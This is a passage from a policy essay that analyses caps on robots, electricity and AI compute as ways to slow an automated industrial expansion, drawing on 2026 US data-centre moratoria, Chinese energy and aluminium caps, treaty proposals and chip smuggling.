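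The revenue also depends on how long a permit lasts. In a year when the stock of robots quadruples to 80 million, the government collects $16 trillion if firms must buy permits again every year. If a permit lasts as long as the robot, the government sells permits only for the 60 million new robots and collects $12 trillion.

Given the intense demand the scenario implies, its price of $200,000 is plausible for a yearly permit but far too low for a lifetime one, at least at today's wages. If Forethought's $100,000 humanoid, which does $240,000 of work a year, lasts five years, it earns $1.1 million more than it cost, and competing bidders would push the price of a lifetime permit towards that sum. A yearly permit would be worth about $220,000. But eighty million robots working day and night could supply more than twice the hours of the entire American workforce, which would push down wages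 for physical work and, with them, the value of a permit.

The dividends for later years are much harder to check. Benzinga and Buying Into the Singularity, a podcast with two of the scenario's authors, both give $1 million a person by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten starts the dividend at $25,000 in 2033 and has it reach $1.6 million in 2035. At $1 million each, 270 million adults would receive $270 trillion a year, about nine times present American GDP. Three years of 80% growth would multiply the economy by less than six, so the American economy of 2032 would have to be about 50% larger than today's for total output in 2035 just to match the dividend. The dollar amounts include an adjustment for extreme deflation, which may explain the gap, but they can't be used to write a budget.

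The dividend matters politically because the scenario leaves only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. A voter who lives on permit fees has a reason to defend the cap, since permits are valuable only while scarce. But in Astral Codex Ten's account the dividend rises with the production of computing power, so that voter also gains whenever the government raises the ceiling on chips. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes a common worry that any such income lasts only as long as the state supports it. People who neither work nor own the robots would have little to bargain with if a later government kept the fees.

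### Selling permits or giving them away

Many existing cap-and-trade systems give firms free permits to keep them from moving somewhere with laxer rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes free permits for AI too. The scheme would limit the electric power that large companies use to run AI models for customers. It would exempt the training of new models, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap there would damage research.

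Each company would receive an allowance

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*,

where *O* is the amount of computing the company does, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an adjustment that officials can make for each company. A company that needs less power than the benchmark has allowances left over and can sell them to less efficient rivals.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that trading reduces the use of computing. In their model a company chooses the number of operations, *x*, that gives it the best balance between performance and cost. Each operation costs *a*, and *k* describes how performance improves with more computing. Without a cap, the company uses

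*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If allowances trade at a price *b* per operation, it uses

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

The second number is smaller because every operation the company performs uses up an allowance it could have sold. If *k* is 1 and the allowance costs three times as much as the computing, use falls by half.

The size of the allowance does not appear in either formula. A company in this model does the same amount of computing whether the government gives it ten allowances or a million, because it can always buy or sell the difference at the price *b*. That cannot be true of the whole market, where somebody must sell every allowance that somebody else buys. Suppose all companies are alike and each may perform *F* operations. No company then has a reason to trade, each performs exactly *F*, and the price settles at

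*b* = *k*/*F*^(*k* + 1) − *a*,

or at zero if *F* is more than companies want to use. The ceiling is what creates the price and cuts the computing. Bornstein and Bedi assume a positive price at the outset, so their theorem does not show that their own scheme would produce one.

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme may set no ceiling. Since *O* is the company's own computing, a company that does ten times as much computing receives ten times the allowance. This rewards efficiency, which is one of their aims, along with lower emissions and extra income for small companies, but it would not slow an expansion. If officials gave factories robot permits in proportion to their output, the number of permits would grow as fast as the factories.

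Officials could instead hand out permits according to how many robots each firm owned in some past year. That would preserve the cap, but firms that expected the rule would buy robots early to claim a larger share. An auction avoids this problem and funds the dividend. However, it gives firms more reason to move abroad, so it depends more on other countries also having a cap.

### What counts as a robot?

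Chips are much easier to define than robots. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs $40,000, so a phone or laptop that costs less cannot contain one. Officials can also compare different chips, because all of them do arithmetic. A cap of five billion H100-equivalents limits performance, so a company cannot escape it by designing a better chip.

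A cap of eighty million robots would limit the number of machines but not how much work each one could do. If a robot costs $100,000 and its permit costs $200,000, a manufacturer would benefit from putting eight arms on one body or spending heavily to make each machine faster. After Japan agreed in 1981 to limit the number of cars it sold to the United States, Japanese manufacturers similarly sent larger and better-equipped cars.

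Other machines might need no permit at all. A law written around humanoids would soon miss most of the robot workforce. A self-driving excavator, for example, does a builder's work without looking like a robot. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots will not necessarily resemble people or keep using workstations designed for them. Automated production lines would also be hard to count, because one line could be treated as one machine or as two hundred.

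Officials could count components instead. Precision reducers are a good candidate while they remain scarce, and counting them would account for the machine with eight arms. But AI Frontiers also argues that simple hardware can do much skilled work when AI controls it. If so, manufacturers could design robots that don't need the reducers. Officials could also issue permits by motor power, as some countries tax cars by engine size. This would be harder to evade, but it would treat an excavator as a greater danger than a small robot that assembles chips.

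### Dividing the cap between China and the United States

The hardest part to negotiate may be each country's share. China has about two million industrial robots and the United States roughly 400,000. China has about four times as many people and, at market exchange rates, about two-thirds of the GDP. If the American ceiling is 80 million, China's would be about 400 million if shares were based on existing robots, 320 million if they were based on population, and 53 million if they were based on GDP.

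| Rule for sharing | China's ceiling |
|---|---|
| In proportion to GDP | about 50 million |
| Same number for each country | 80 million |
| In proportion to population | about 330 million |
| In proportion to existing robots | about 400 million |

None of these is an obvious compromise. America would object to basing shares on existing robots, and sharing by population would narrow China's lead only slightly. The initial split would also last, because two countries that both grow fourfold each year keep the same ratio, although the scenario does have the countries rebalance their shares of robots. They might also trade one cap against the other, since America leads in AI chips and China in robots. China could accept a smaller share of robots in return for a larger share of chips, but each country would then give up part of its lead.

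American politicians may disagree about how high to set the cap. One party could demand a low cap to protect jobs and the other a high one to create wealth, and any change of government would then reopen the bargain with China.

### Is 2032 too late?

If AI and robots displace large numbers of workers before 2032, American voters will demand limits sooner. Chinese leaders may feel less of that pressure, and a cap America had already adopted on its own would complicate the talks.

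Governments could also start with an agreement on chips alone and add robots a year or two later. While robots are few, they add little to a country's ability to rebuild chip factories, and arguments over how to define and share them could delay a deal on chips.

A robot cap would do little for office workers, whenever it started. In the scenario, 60 million AI agents are running continuously at 20 times human speed by 2033, equivalent to at least 1.2 billion people. These agents would not need robot permits, so only the cap on chips would limit them. The start date matters more for manual workers. A government that might want a cap in 2032 would need a register of robots several years earlier. Without one, it would have to set the cap using figures that firms had a strong incentive to misstate.

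### China's ceiling on aluminium

China already has a tradable cap on aluminium smelting capacity. It set the limit at about 45 million tonnes a year in 2017, after companies had spent years building far more smelters than the central government wanted. A company that wants to build a smelter must first obtain the quota of one that is closing. Companies can buy quotas from each other, including across provincial borders. As economists would hope, some capacity has moved from coal-fired Shandong in the east to Yunnan in the south-west, which has plentiful hydropower, while the total has stayed fixed.

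Authorities had to force producers to comply with the ceiling, because local governments had welcomed smelters that Beijing had never approved. In 2017 Shandong's government made China Hongqiao, the country's largest producer, close 2.68 million tonnes of capacity, equal to 6% of the national ceiling. Officials in Xinjiang stopped work on other plants before they were finished. Smelters are far easier to find than a workshop full of robots, because a smelter that makes a million tonnes a year needs about 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, the output of a large power station.

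Output kept rising under the ceiling, from about 32 million tonnes in 2017 to 44 million in 2024 and close to 45 million in 2025. Smelters had room to grow for most of that time, so the cap has been tested only briefly. It has held so far, even though high profits have given companies good reason to add capacity. A limit on capacity is also slightly looser than a limit on output, because a smelter can make a little extra metal by running more current through its equipment than the rated amount.

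Chinese companies have responded by building smelters abroad, especially in Indonesia, where the metals group Tsingshan and its partner Huafon have opened one on the island of Sulawesi. This leakage is tolerable for aluminium, but it would be more serious for robots because a robot factory outside the zones, unlike a smelter, could build more factories like itself. Suppose a country outside the agreement started with a hundredth as many robots as the countries inside it. If its stock doubled every four months while theirs doubled every six, it would catch up in less than seven years.

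## Can limits on electricity hold back automated industry?

Large factories and data centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. A utility meters what they use, the power reaches them through a few high-voltage connections, and their owners usually need permits before they build. Officials could use those connections and permits to slow an expansion without counting robots or agreeing on a definition of one.

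In some places, the wait for a grid connection already slows growth. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, planned to connect large users in groups. According to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, the first group could get most of the power available until 2032, and later applicants may wait years for new transmission lines.

Several American politicians tried to use this kind of control in 2026. Their measures covered data centres, which run AI, but not the factories and robots it might direct.

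| Measure | Threshold | Legal basis | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts (MW) | Governor's order | In force since July 14 |
| New York, Responsible Data Center Development Act | 20 MW | Bill that the legislature passed in June | Awaiting the governor's decision, due by the end of the year |
| Maine, LD 307 | 20 MW | Bill that the legislature passed in April | Governor vetoed it on April 24 |
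| Texas pause | Probably 75 MW | Governor's directives to regulators | Environmental permits resumed in November; grid audit due on December 10 |
| United States, S. 4214 | 20 MW, or any size if used for AI "at scale" | Bill introduced in March | In a Senate committee |

### How the 2026 measures work

Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops New York's environment department from issuing discretionary permits for the largest data centres. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the pause lasts until the state finishes a general study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The study's legal basis is the State Environmental Quality Review Act, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Projects can go ahead if their applications were complete before July 14 or they need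 only local permits.

The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. The manufacturing exemption is a large gap for anyone worried about automated industry, because the order would let a company run the AI that directs its robot factories in a data centre of any size, as long as manufacturing remained the centre's main use.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill. Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026) describes a one-year ban on new permits that exempts projects under construction and amendments to existing approvals. Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill by late November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

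Maine would have been the first state with a moratorium on data centers, lasting until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She supports a pause in principle but objected that the bill had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

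The Texas pause covered far more planned construction. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data centre in the queue for a grid connection before any could move forward. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, puts the queue at more than 1,800 projects, though not all were data centres. The size threshold for an audit is uncertain, but Greenberg Traurig, in *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*, infers that Abbott meant projects of 75 MW or more, because those are the ones ERCOT reviews.

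In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. But in October campaigners noticed that the state environment agency was still clearing some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency eventually shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper so that staff could review each application.

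Because the pause depended on the governor's letters, it could end as quickly as it began. The agency resumed normal permitting in mid-November, when ERCOT had collected data for the audit but not reported on it. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). By then Abbott had lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new pause after she takes office in January.

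The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) goes much further. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release, protecting workers from displacement and sharing the wealth from AI. Future data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the climate, and nearby communities could reject them. Even then, the moratorium would continue until a law expressly ended it. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold future permits, but the bill sets no fines. The bill is unlikely to pass either chamber, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

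### Electricity bills or human control?

Supporters of the state measures mostly cited electricity bills, water and strain on the grid. The stated reason for Hochul's order is that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large users need. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) mainly concerns grid reliability, but also raises questions about tax breaks, water and noise.

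Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who announced the federal bill together, did argue that people could lose control of AI. The bill's findings include AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, calls for a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

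The reason for a limit affects what developers must do to satisfy it. If the limit is meant to protect households from paying for a data centre's power lines, the developer can pay for them, and if it is meant to keep the grid from failing, the developer can build a power station. Neither remedy makes the expansion easier to oversee, and both could speed it up. New York is considering making data centres pay for their own generation, including on their own sites, according to the Office of the New York Governor's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Texas Governor Abbott also wants data centres to supply their own generating capacity, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting With State Agency* (2026).

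### How much power would a million robots use?

Figure AI, an American manufacturer of humanoid robots, says its Figure 03 has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and runs for five hours at peak performance, which implies an average power draw of about 460 watts. In 2022, Tesla gave a similar figure of 500 watts for its Optimus prototype walking briskly.

At 500 watts each, a million robots working at once would draw 500 MW, plus perhaps a tenth more for losses in charging. One large data centre can use more than that. According to Kern, Oracle has delivered six of the eight buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI puts their power at 618 MW. If each robot also needed a whole H100 chip in a data centre to direct it, the chips would draw another 700 MW.

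A 50 MW threshold would miss almost any group of robots, because reaching it would take 100,000 humanoids, about 14 times as many as manufacturers sold in 2025.

The caps in *AI 2040* also show that an electricity limit would affect chips much more than robots. America's 80 million robots would draw 40 gigawatts (GW), less than half the record peak demand on the Texas grid. The country's five billion H100-equivalents would draw 3,500 GW at the H100's efficiency, about seven times America's average electricity use today. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 40% more efficient each year. Ten years at that rate would reduce the chips' draw to about 120 GW, still three times that of the robots, before counting cooling.

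Improvements in efficiency would also loosen any limit over time. Even if a government allowed no increase in electricity use, a 40% yearly gain in efficiency would let computing power double about every two years, provided operators kept replacing their chips. The federal bill would block this by banning upgrades.

Factories use far more electricity than the robots inside them. American industry uses about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 114 GW. Doubling its output by present methods would take another 114 GW, about 180 times the power of the six buildings in Abilene. A limit on electricity could therefore restrain robots that build robot factories, but only if it covered the plants that smelt metal and make chips and parts, which none of the American measures does.

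### China's limits on energy

China has tested energy limits in a fast-growing economy on a larger scale than any other country. From 2006 the central government set targets for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. Its 2016–2020 plan added a ceiling on total energy use, and the two policies became known as dual control. Beijing divided the targets among the provinces, which divided them among cities and large firms. Local officials who missed their targets risked losing promotions.

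Total energy use is intensity multiplied by GDP, so the two targets together imply a limit on growth. The 2016–2020 plan let energy use rise from about 4.3 billion to 5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent, the energy in that much coal, while intensity fell by 15%. An economy that exactly met both targets would have grown by a factor of

(5 / 4.3) / (1 − 0.15) = 1.37,

which is 6.5% a year. The government's target for economic growth was also at least 6.5% a year. Planners had set a ceiling that fitted the growth they already wanted. If output had doubled every year with no change in intensity, energy use would have reached the ceiling in under three months.

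The limits began to constrain industry in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic. In August the national planning agency gave nine provinces its worst rating because their energy intensity had risen in the first half of the year. They included Guangdong and Jiangsu, two of the country's largest exporters. Some provinces then rationed electricity to factories to meet their targets for the year. Yunnan ordered silicon producers to keep output 90% below the August level until December, and the price of silicon rose sharply.

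Dual control was only one cause of that autumn's power cuts. Coal had become expensive while the state held down the price of electricity, so power stations lost money on the power they generated and cut output. That explains most of the blackouts that hit homes in the north-east.

Beijing soon relaxed the rules. It told coal mines to produce more and let electricity prices rise, and in December it announced that new renewable energy would no longer count towards the ceiling. For the five years from 2026, the main binding target is carbon emissions per unit of GDP, with a secondary target for total emissions. These targets make sense as climate policy but, unlike the ceiling, they don't limit the size of industry. A robot factory that ran entirely on solar power could double every year without increasing its emissions from electricity.

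Chinese firms also found ways to evade the limits. When local governments cut power to factories in 2010 to meet a deadline, many switched to diesel generators, which contributed to a national diesel shortage. *Regulating Conglomerates*, a paper by Qiaoyi Chen, Zhao Chen and colleagues, studied an energy-saving programme for China's largest industrial firms. The firms cut output instead of becoming more efficient, and their parent groups recovered about 40% of the lost output by moving production to sister companies outside the programme.

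Bitcoin mining offers a closer comparison with AI, because miners also fill large buildings with computers. In 2021 Inner Mongolia ordered its Bitcoin mines to close after missing its energy targets, and a national crackdown followed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July 2021 but was back above a fifth by September. Many miners had moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, and others had apparently carried on in secret. The estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the true share may never have reached zero.

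China's central government controlled the grid and the careers of the officials who enforced its targets. Few other governments could match that control. It still backed down within months when the limits on electricity threatened growth of about 8% a year.

### Staying small, leaving the grid or moving away

A developer can avoid a per-site limit by keeping each site just below the threshold. New York's order applies to data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 MW (Linklaters, 2026), so a developer cannot avoid it by building a larger site and promising to use only part of it. But a company that wanted 500 MW could build eleven sites of 46 MW each and link them by optical fibre. Splitting the capacity would cost more and make it harder to train a single large model, but it would matter less for running finished models, including those that control robots.

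The U.S. Senate bill partly addresses this by treating neighbouring sites under common ownership as one data centre, along with those that are "otherwise connected". A court would have to decide whether a fibre link counts as a connection. The bill would also cover a site of any size used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define.

Developers can also generate their own power. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from a gas-fired plant in West Texas, starting in 2028, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. That is more than four times the power of the Abilene buildings. The plant will not need a connection to ERCOT's grid, so a pause on grid connections would not affect it. ERCOT also could not shut it down under a Texas law that requires large users to accept being cut off in a grid emergency.

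Gas plants still need air-pollution permits, which gives regulators a second chance to stop them, but Texas shows how easily they can miss it. Days after Abbott's September order, the environment agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that negotiators in Illinois were still arguing about whether data centres could run backup diesel generators to stay online around the clock.

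Solar panels need no air permit. To supply a million robots around the clock, a company would need about 2 GW of panels, covering at least 40 square kilometres, and many batteries. Officials could easily find a site that large by satellite, but they would need a law that let them stop it. They could require a licence for any large generator, whether or not it was connected to the grid. They could also watch the supply of gas turbines, since three companies make most of the world's large ones.

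Regulators may not know which projects plan to operate off the grid. For 63% of medium-sized projects in the Texas audit, respondents could not say whether the project would be self-sufficient in power, according to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*.

A third way round a state limit is to build in another state. New York's grid operator had requests for nearly 12 GW of data-centre power in May. If all those projects moved to Texas, they would add less than 3% to the 474 GW already in ERCOT's queue. Much of that queue will never be built, partly because developers apply in several places for the same project. Texas now makes them disclose duplicate requests within the state, but a developer that has also applied in Ohio loses little if New York rejects its project. According to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026), at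 least 15 other states are considering pauses, which would leave developers fewer places to build.

A national moratorium would close this route inside the United States. To discourage moves abroad, the federal bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without similar laws. The export ban would work only while those countries depended on American hardware.

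### What opponents of a moratorium argue

Opponents say a moratorium gives up investment to solve problems that ordinary rules could handle. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the 2026 election, accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and asked why she had not worked out the rules in her previous four years in office. Others say a moratorium would give China the lead in AI, an argument that could be made against almost any national limit on AI.

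A moratorium may prevent fewer permanent jobs than its opponents suggest. Oracle's representatives promise 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune reports that about 100 people could run the campus. The tax revenue is more substantial, at about $30 million a year, though rents in the city have risen by nearly half. A moratorium would probably do the most harm to people elsewhere who would have used the computing power.

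In Maine, Mills had a narrower objection, that the bill would hurt the town of Jay, which needed the investment and wanted the project. The bill's sponsor replied that one project was not worth the risk to everyone's electricity bills and the grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. An exemption for Jay might have saved the bill, but other towns with a closed mill could then have asked for one too.

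Some of the industry can tolerate a limited pause. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the legislature's bill, which may mean the order places little burden on them.

The critics are right that a moratorium is a poor way to protect households from higher bills. A state can instead charge data centres for the power lines they need, and Texas already makes them pay most of the cost. But these charges do not keep industrial expansion within human oversight, and a moratorium on data centres alone does so only partly.

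### Electricity has too many uses

A more basic objection is that electricity has many uses. A meter shows that a site drew 50 MW, but not whether it was training an AI model, streaming films or melting scrap metal. A regulator who looked for dangerous AI by monitoring electricity use would flag thousands of ordinary businesses.

The federal bill counts a site above 20 MW as an AI data centre if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. Both features are common in AI data centres, but scientific supercomputers have them too. The pattern of electricity use can also help identify AI training, because thousands of chips training one model tend to raise and lower their demand together. Operators can hide this pattern with batteries, but they also have an innocent reason to use them, because sudden swings in demand can damage the grid.

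Inspectors could still use electricity data to decide where to look. They would have to find out what a site was doing by other means, such as checking its chips.

If the aim is to slow industry as a whole, a ceiling on all electricity use would cover smelters, chip plants and data centres without anyone having to define them. But it could take effect too late. Suppose automated industry uses 1% of a country's electricity and doubles every year, while other uses stay the same. A ceiling that starts at current total use and rises by 2% a year would not limit growth until the third year, when automated industry would be approaching eight times its original size.

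Once the ceiling did restrict electricity use, other users would probably suffer before automated factories. A robot drawing 500 watts around the clock uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs an American factory roughly $350. If it does $240,000 worth of work, as Forethought assumes, its owner could pay more than a hundred times as much for power and still make a large profit, but households could not afford such prices. In 2010 the Chinese county of Anping cut power to homes and a hospital as well as factories to meet its energy target. A general ceiling would therefore have to reserve electricity for homes, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and officials would again have to decide which factories counted as automated.

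## Can limits on computing power be checked and enforced?

An inspector who finds ten thousand AI chips in a building can tell what the building is for, which isn't possible from an electricity meter. Chip production is also concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most AI chips, for designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compares the chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce.

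Developing a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and they have to sit close together because they exchange data constantly. The largest successful training run spread over distant sites has reached only about 0.1% of the leading models' scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. A regulator would therefore need to watch only a few factories and some very large data centers. China is the main exception, because Huawei designs its own AI chips and SMIC, another Chinese company, makes them. A complete register would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

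### Training, research and deployment

Researchers count computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and an H100 in normal use does about 4 × 10^14 of them a second. A government could limit three different quantities:

- The compute in one training run, the long calculation that produces a finished model.
- The compute a company uses for research in a year, including experiments, failed runs and the production of artificial training data. Calero puts the final training run at only about 10% of this total, though the figure comes mainly from one company in one year.
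- The compute that runs finished models for their users, which researchers call inference or deployment.

Only a limit on deployment would directly slow an economy that already runs on trained AI models. Suppose a company has an AI that can manage robot factories. A ban on larger training runs would not stop the company from copying that AI into every new factory. A cap on research would delay better AI and better robot designs, so growth might stop accelerating, but the number of robots could keep doubling.

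If each robot needed one H100 to direct it, limiting growth in deployment chips to 30% a year would also limit growth in the number of robots to 30% a year, until better software let one chip direct several robots. The limit would have to cover chips inside the robots as well as those in data centres.

### Calero's layers

Calero would combine all three kinds of limit. The main one is a hard cap on the computing power each company can use for research in a year. Just below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises as they use more, and small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap would apply to any single training run.

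Calero gives no figures, but suppose the research cap is 100 units, the tax starts at 50 and no training run may exceed 10. A company that wants 140 units would have to give up 40 and pay tax on 50 of the remaining 100. Without the limit on training runs, it could use all 100 on one model. That limit is also the hardest to evade, because a run that occupies a whole data centre for months is harder to pass off as work for customers than small experiments are.

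Officials could raise the cap for a company that showed it could manage faster progress safely, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research. Calero is wary of letting companies trade their allowances, because those doing the most advanced research could outbid everyone else, and a FLOP spent on that research may be far more dangerous than one spent by a start-up. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it.

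Because a company-level cap restrains only the leaders, it also lets their followers catch up, leaving more companies close to the most dangerous capabilities.

To address unemployment, Calero proposes a tax on deployment that rises with the capability of the model, on the theory that weaker models mostly help workers while stronger ones replace them. Calero is unsure whether this is true, and would make the tax flat if job losses turned out to depend on how much firms used AI rather than on how capable it was. If AI was not replacing workers, Calero would have no tax.

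The deployment tax is the part of the design that would affect automated industry most directly, but it would have to be very high to slow expansion. Renting an H100 for a year costs very roughly $20,000. If the chip directs a robot that does $240,000 of work a year, as Forethought assumes, a 100% tax on the compute would take less than a tenth of the value of that work.

### How low should the ceiling be?

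Aguirre would ban AI systems that take more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote in March 2025. Developers would have to report any system that takes more than 10^25. He would also ban running any one AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP a second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do.

Under Aguirre's proposal, the total for an AI's output includes all the computing that led to it, including the work of other AIs, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Read literally, this rule would count a network of AI-run factories that took orders only from each other as one system. Running at the speed limit, the network would reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or less than four months, and could not continue until a person significantly changed its input. Aguirre does not discuss this case, and tracing the computing through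 thousands of companies would be extremely difficult.

A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit training another model like it, though people could keep using the existing one. The ban might last for decades.

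Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so the rule supports the ban well. But they could do 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the rule would not stop people from secretly training models that should have been monitored.

*Taking control* (2023) also suggests a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, with an exception for one multinational laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another proposal that would ban development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The figures differ so much because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

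Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but they do not cap computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and secure it against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

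| Law or proposal | What it measures | Duties begin | Ban begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training run | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Aguirre | Total compute behind an AI's output | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | Running speed of one system | 10^18 FLOP a second | 10^20 FLOP a second |
| Calero | Company's yearly research | Tax below the cap | Level not given |
| EU AI Act | Training run | 10^25 FLOP | None |
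| California and New York | Training run | 10^26 FLOP | None |

### Finding and watching the chips

A chip register would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would record each chip and its buyer. The rules in *AI 2040* would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling chips.

Registering new chips would not be enough, because a country could train a dangerous model on chips it already had. Scher and colleagues propose looking for existing chips through sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence work, whistleblowers and power readings. Power readings would reveal large sites but not small ones, because sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, no more than a powerful home charger for an electric car.

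A chip can prove roughly where it is by quickly sending a signed reply to a message. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a message from a station in Singapore to a chip in Beijing and back would take at least 30 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km of the station. An owner could make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only by extracting the secret key it signs with.

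This method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, since a developer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. It also does not show whether the chip is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access, and reduce inspections once engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

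Aguirre relies more on the hardware. Each chip would do a fixed amount of computing and then need new permission to continue. Companies would report their compute every quarter, first with honest estimates and later with cryptographic proof. He thinks current chips have the hardware for a simple version of this. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, because remote checks are at an early stage and the owner of a hidden chip can refuse to install the required update.

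For research caps, Calero suggests a rough check on companies' own records. Officials would subtract the compute a company uses for deployment from the total it owns, then compare the remainder with the research compute it has declared.

### What smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking. The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one data centre, they could do 10^24 FLOP in five hours and 10^27 in seven months. But the chips are spread among many buyers, which makes a secret training run of that size much less likely.

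Later cases suggest that smuggling remained a large business. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

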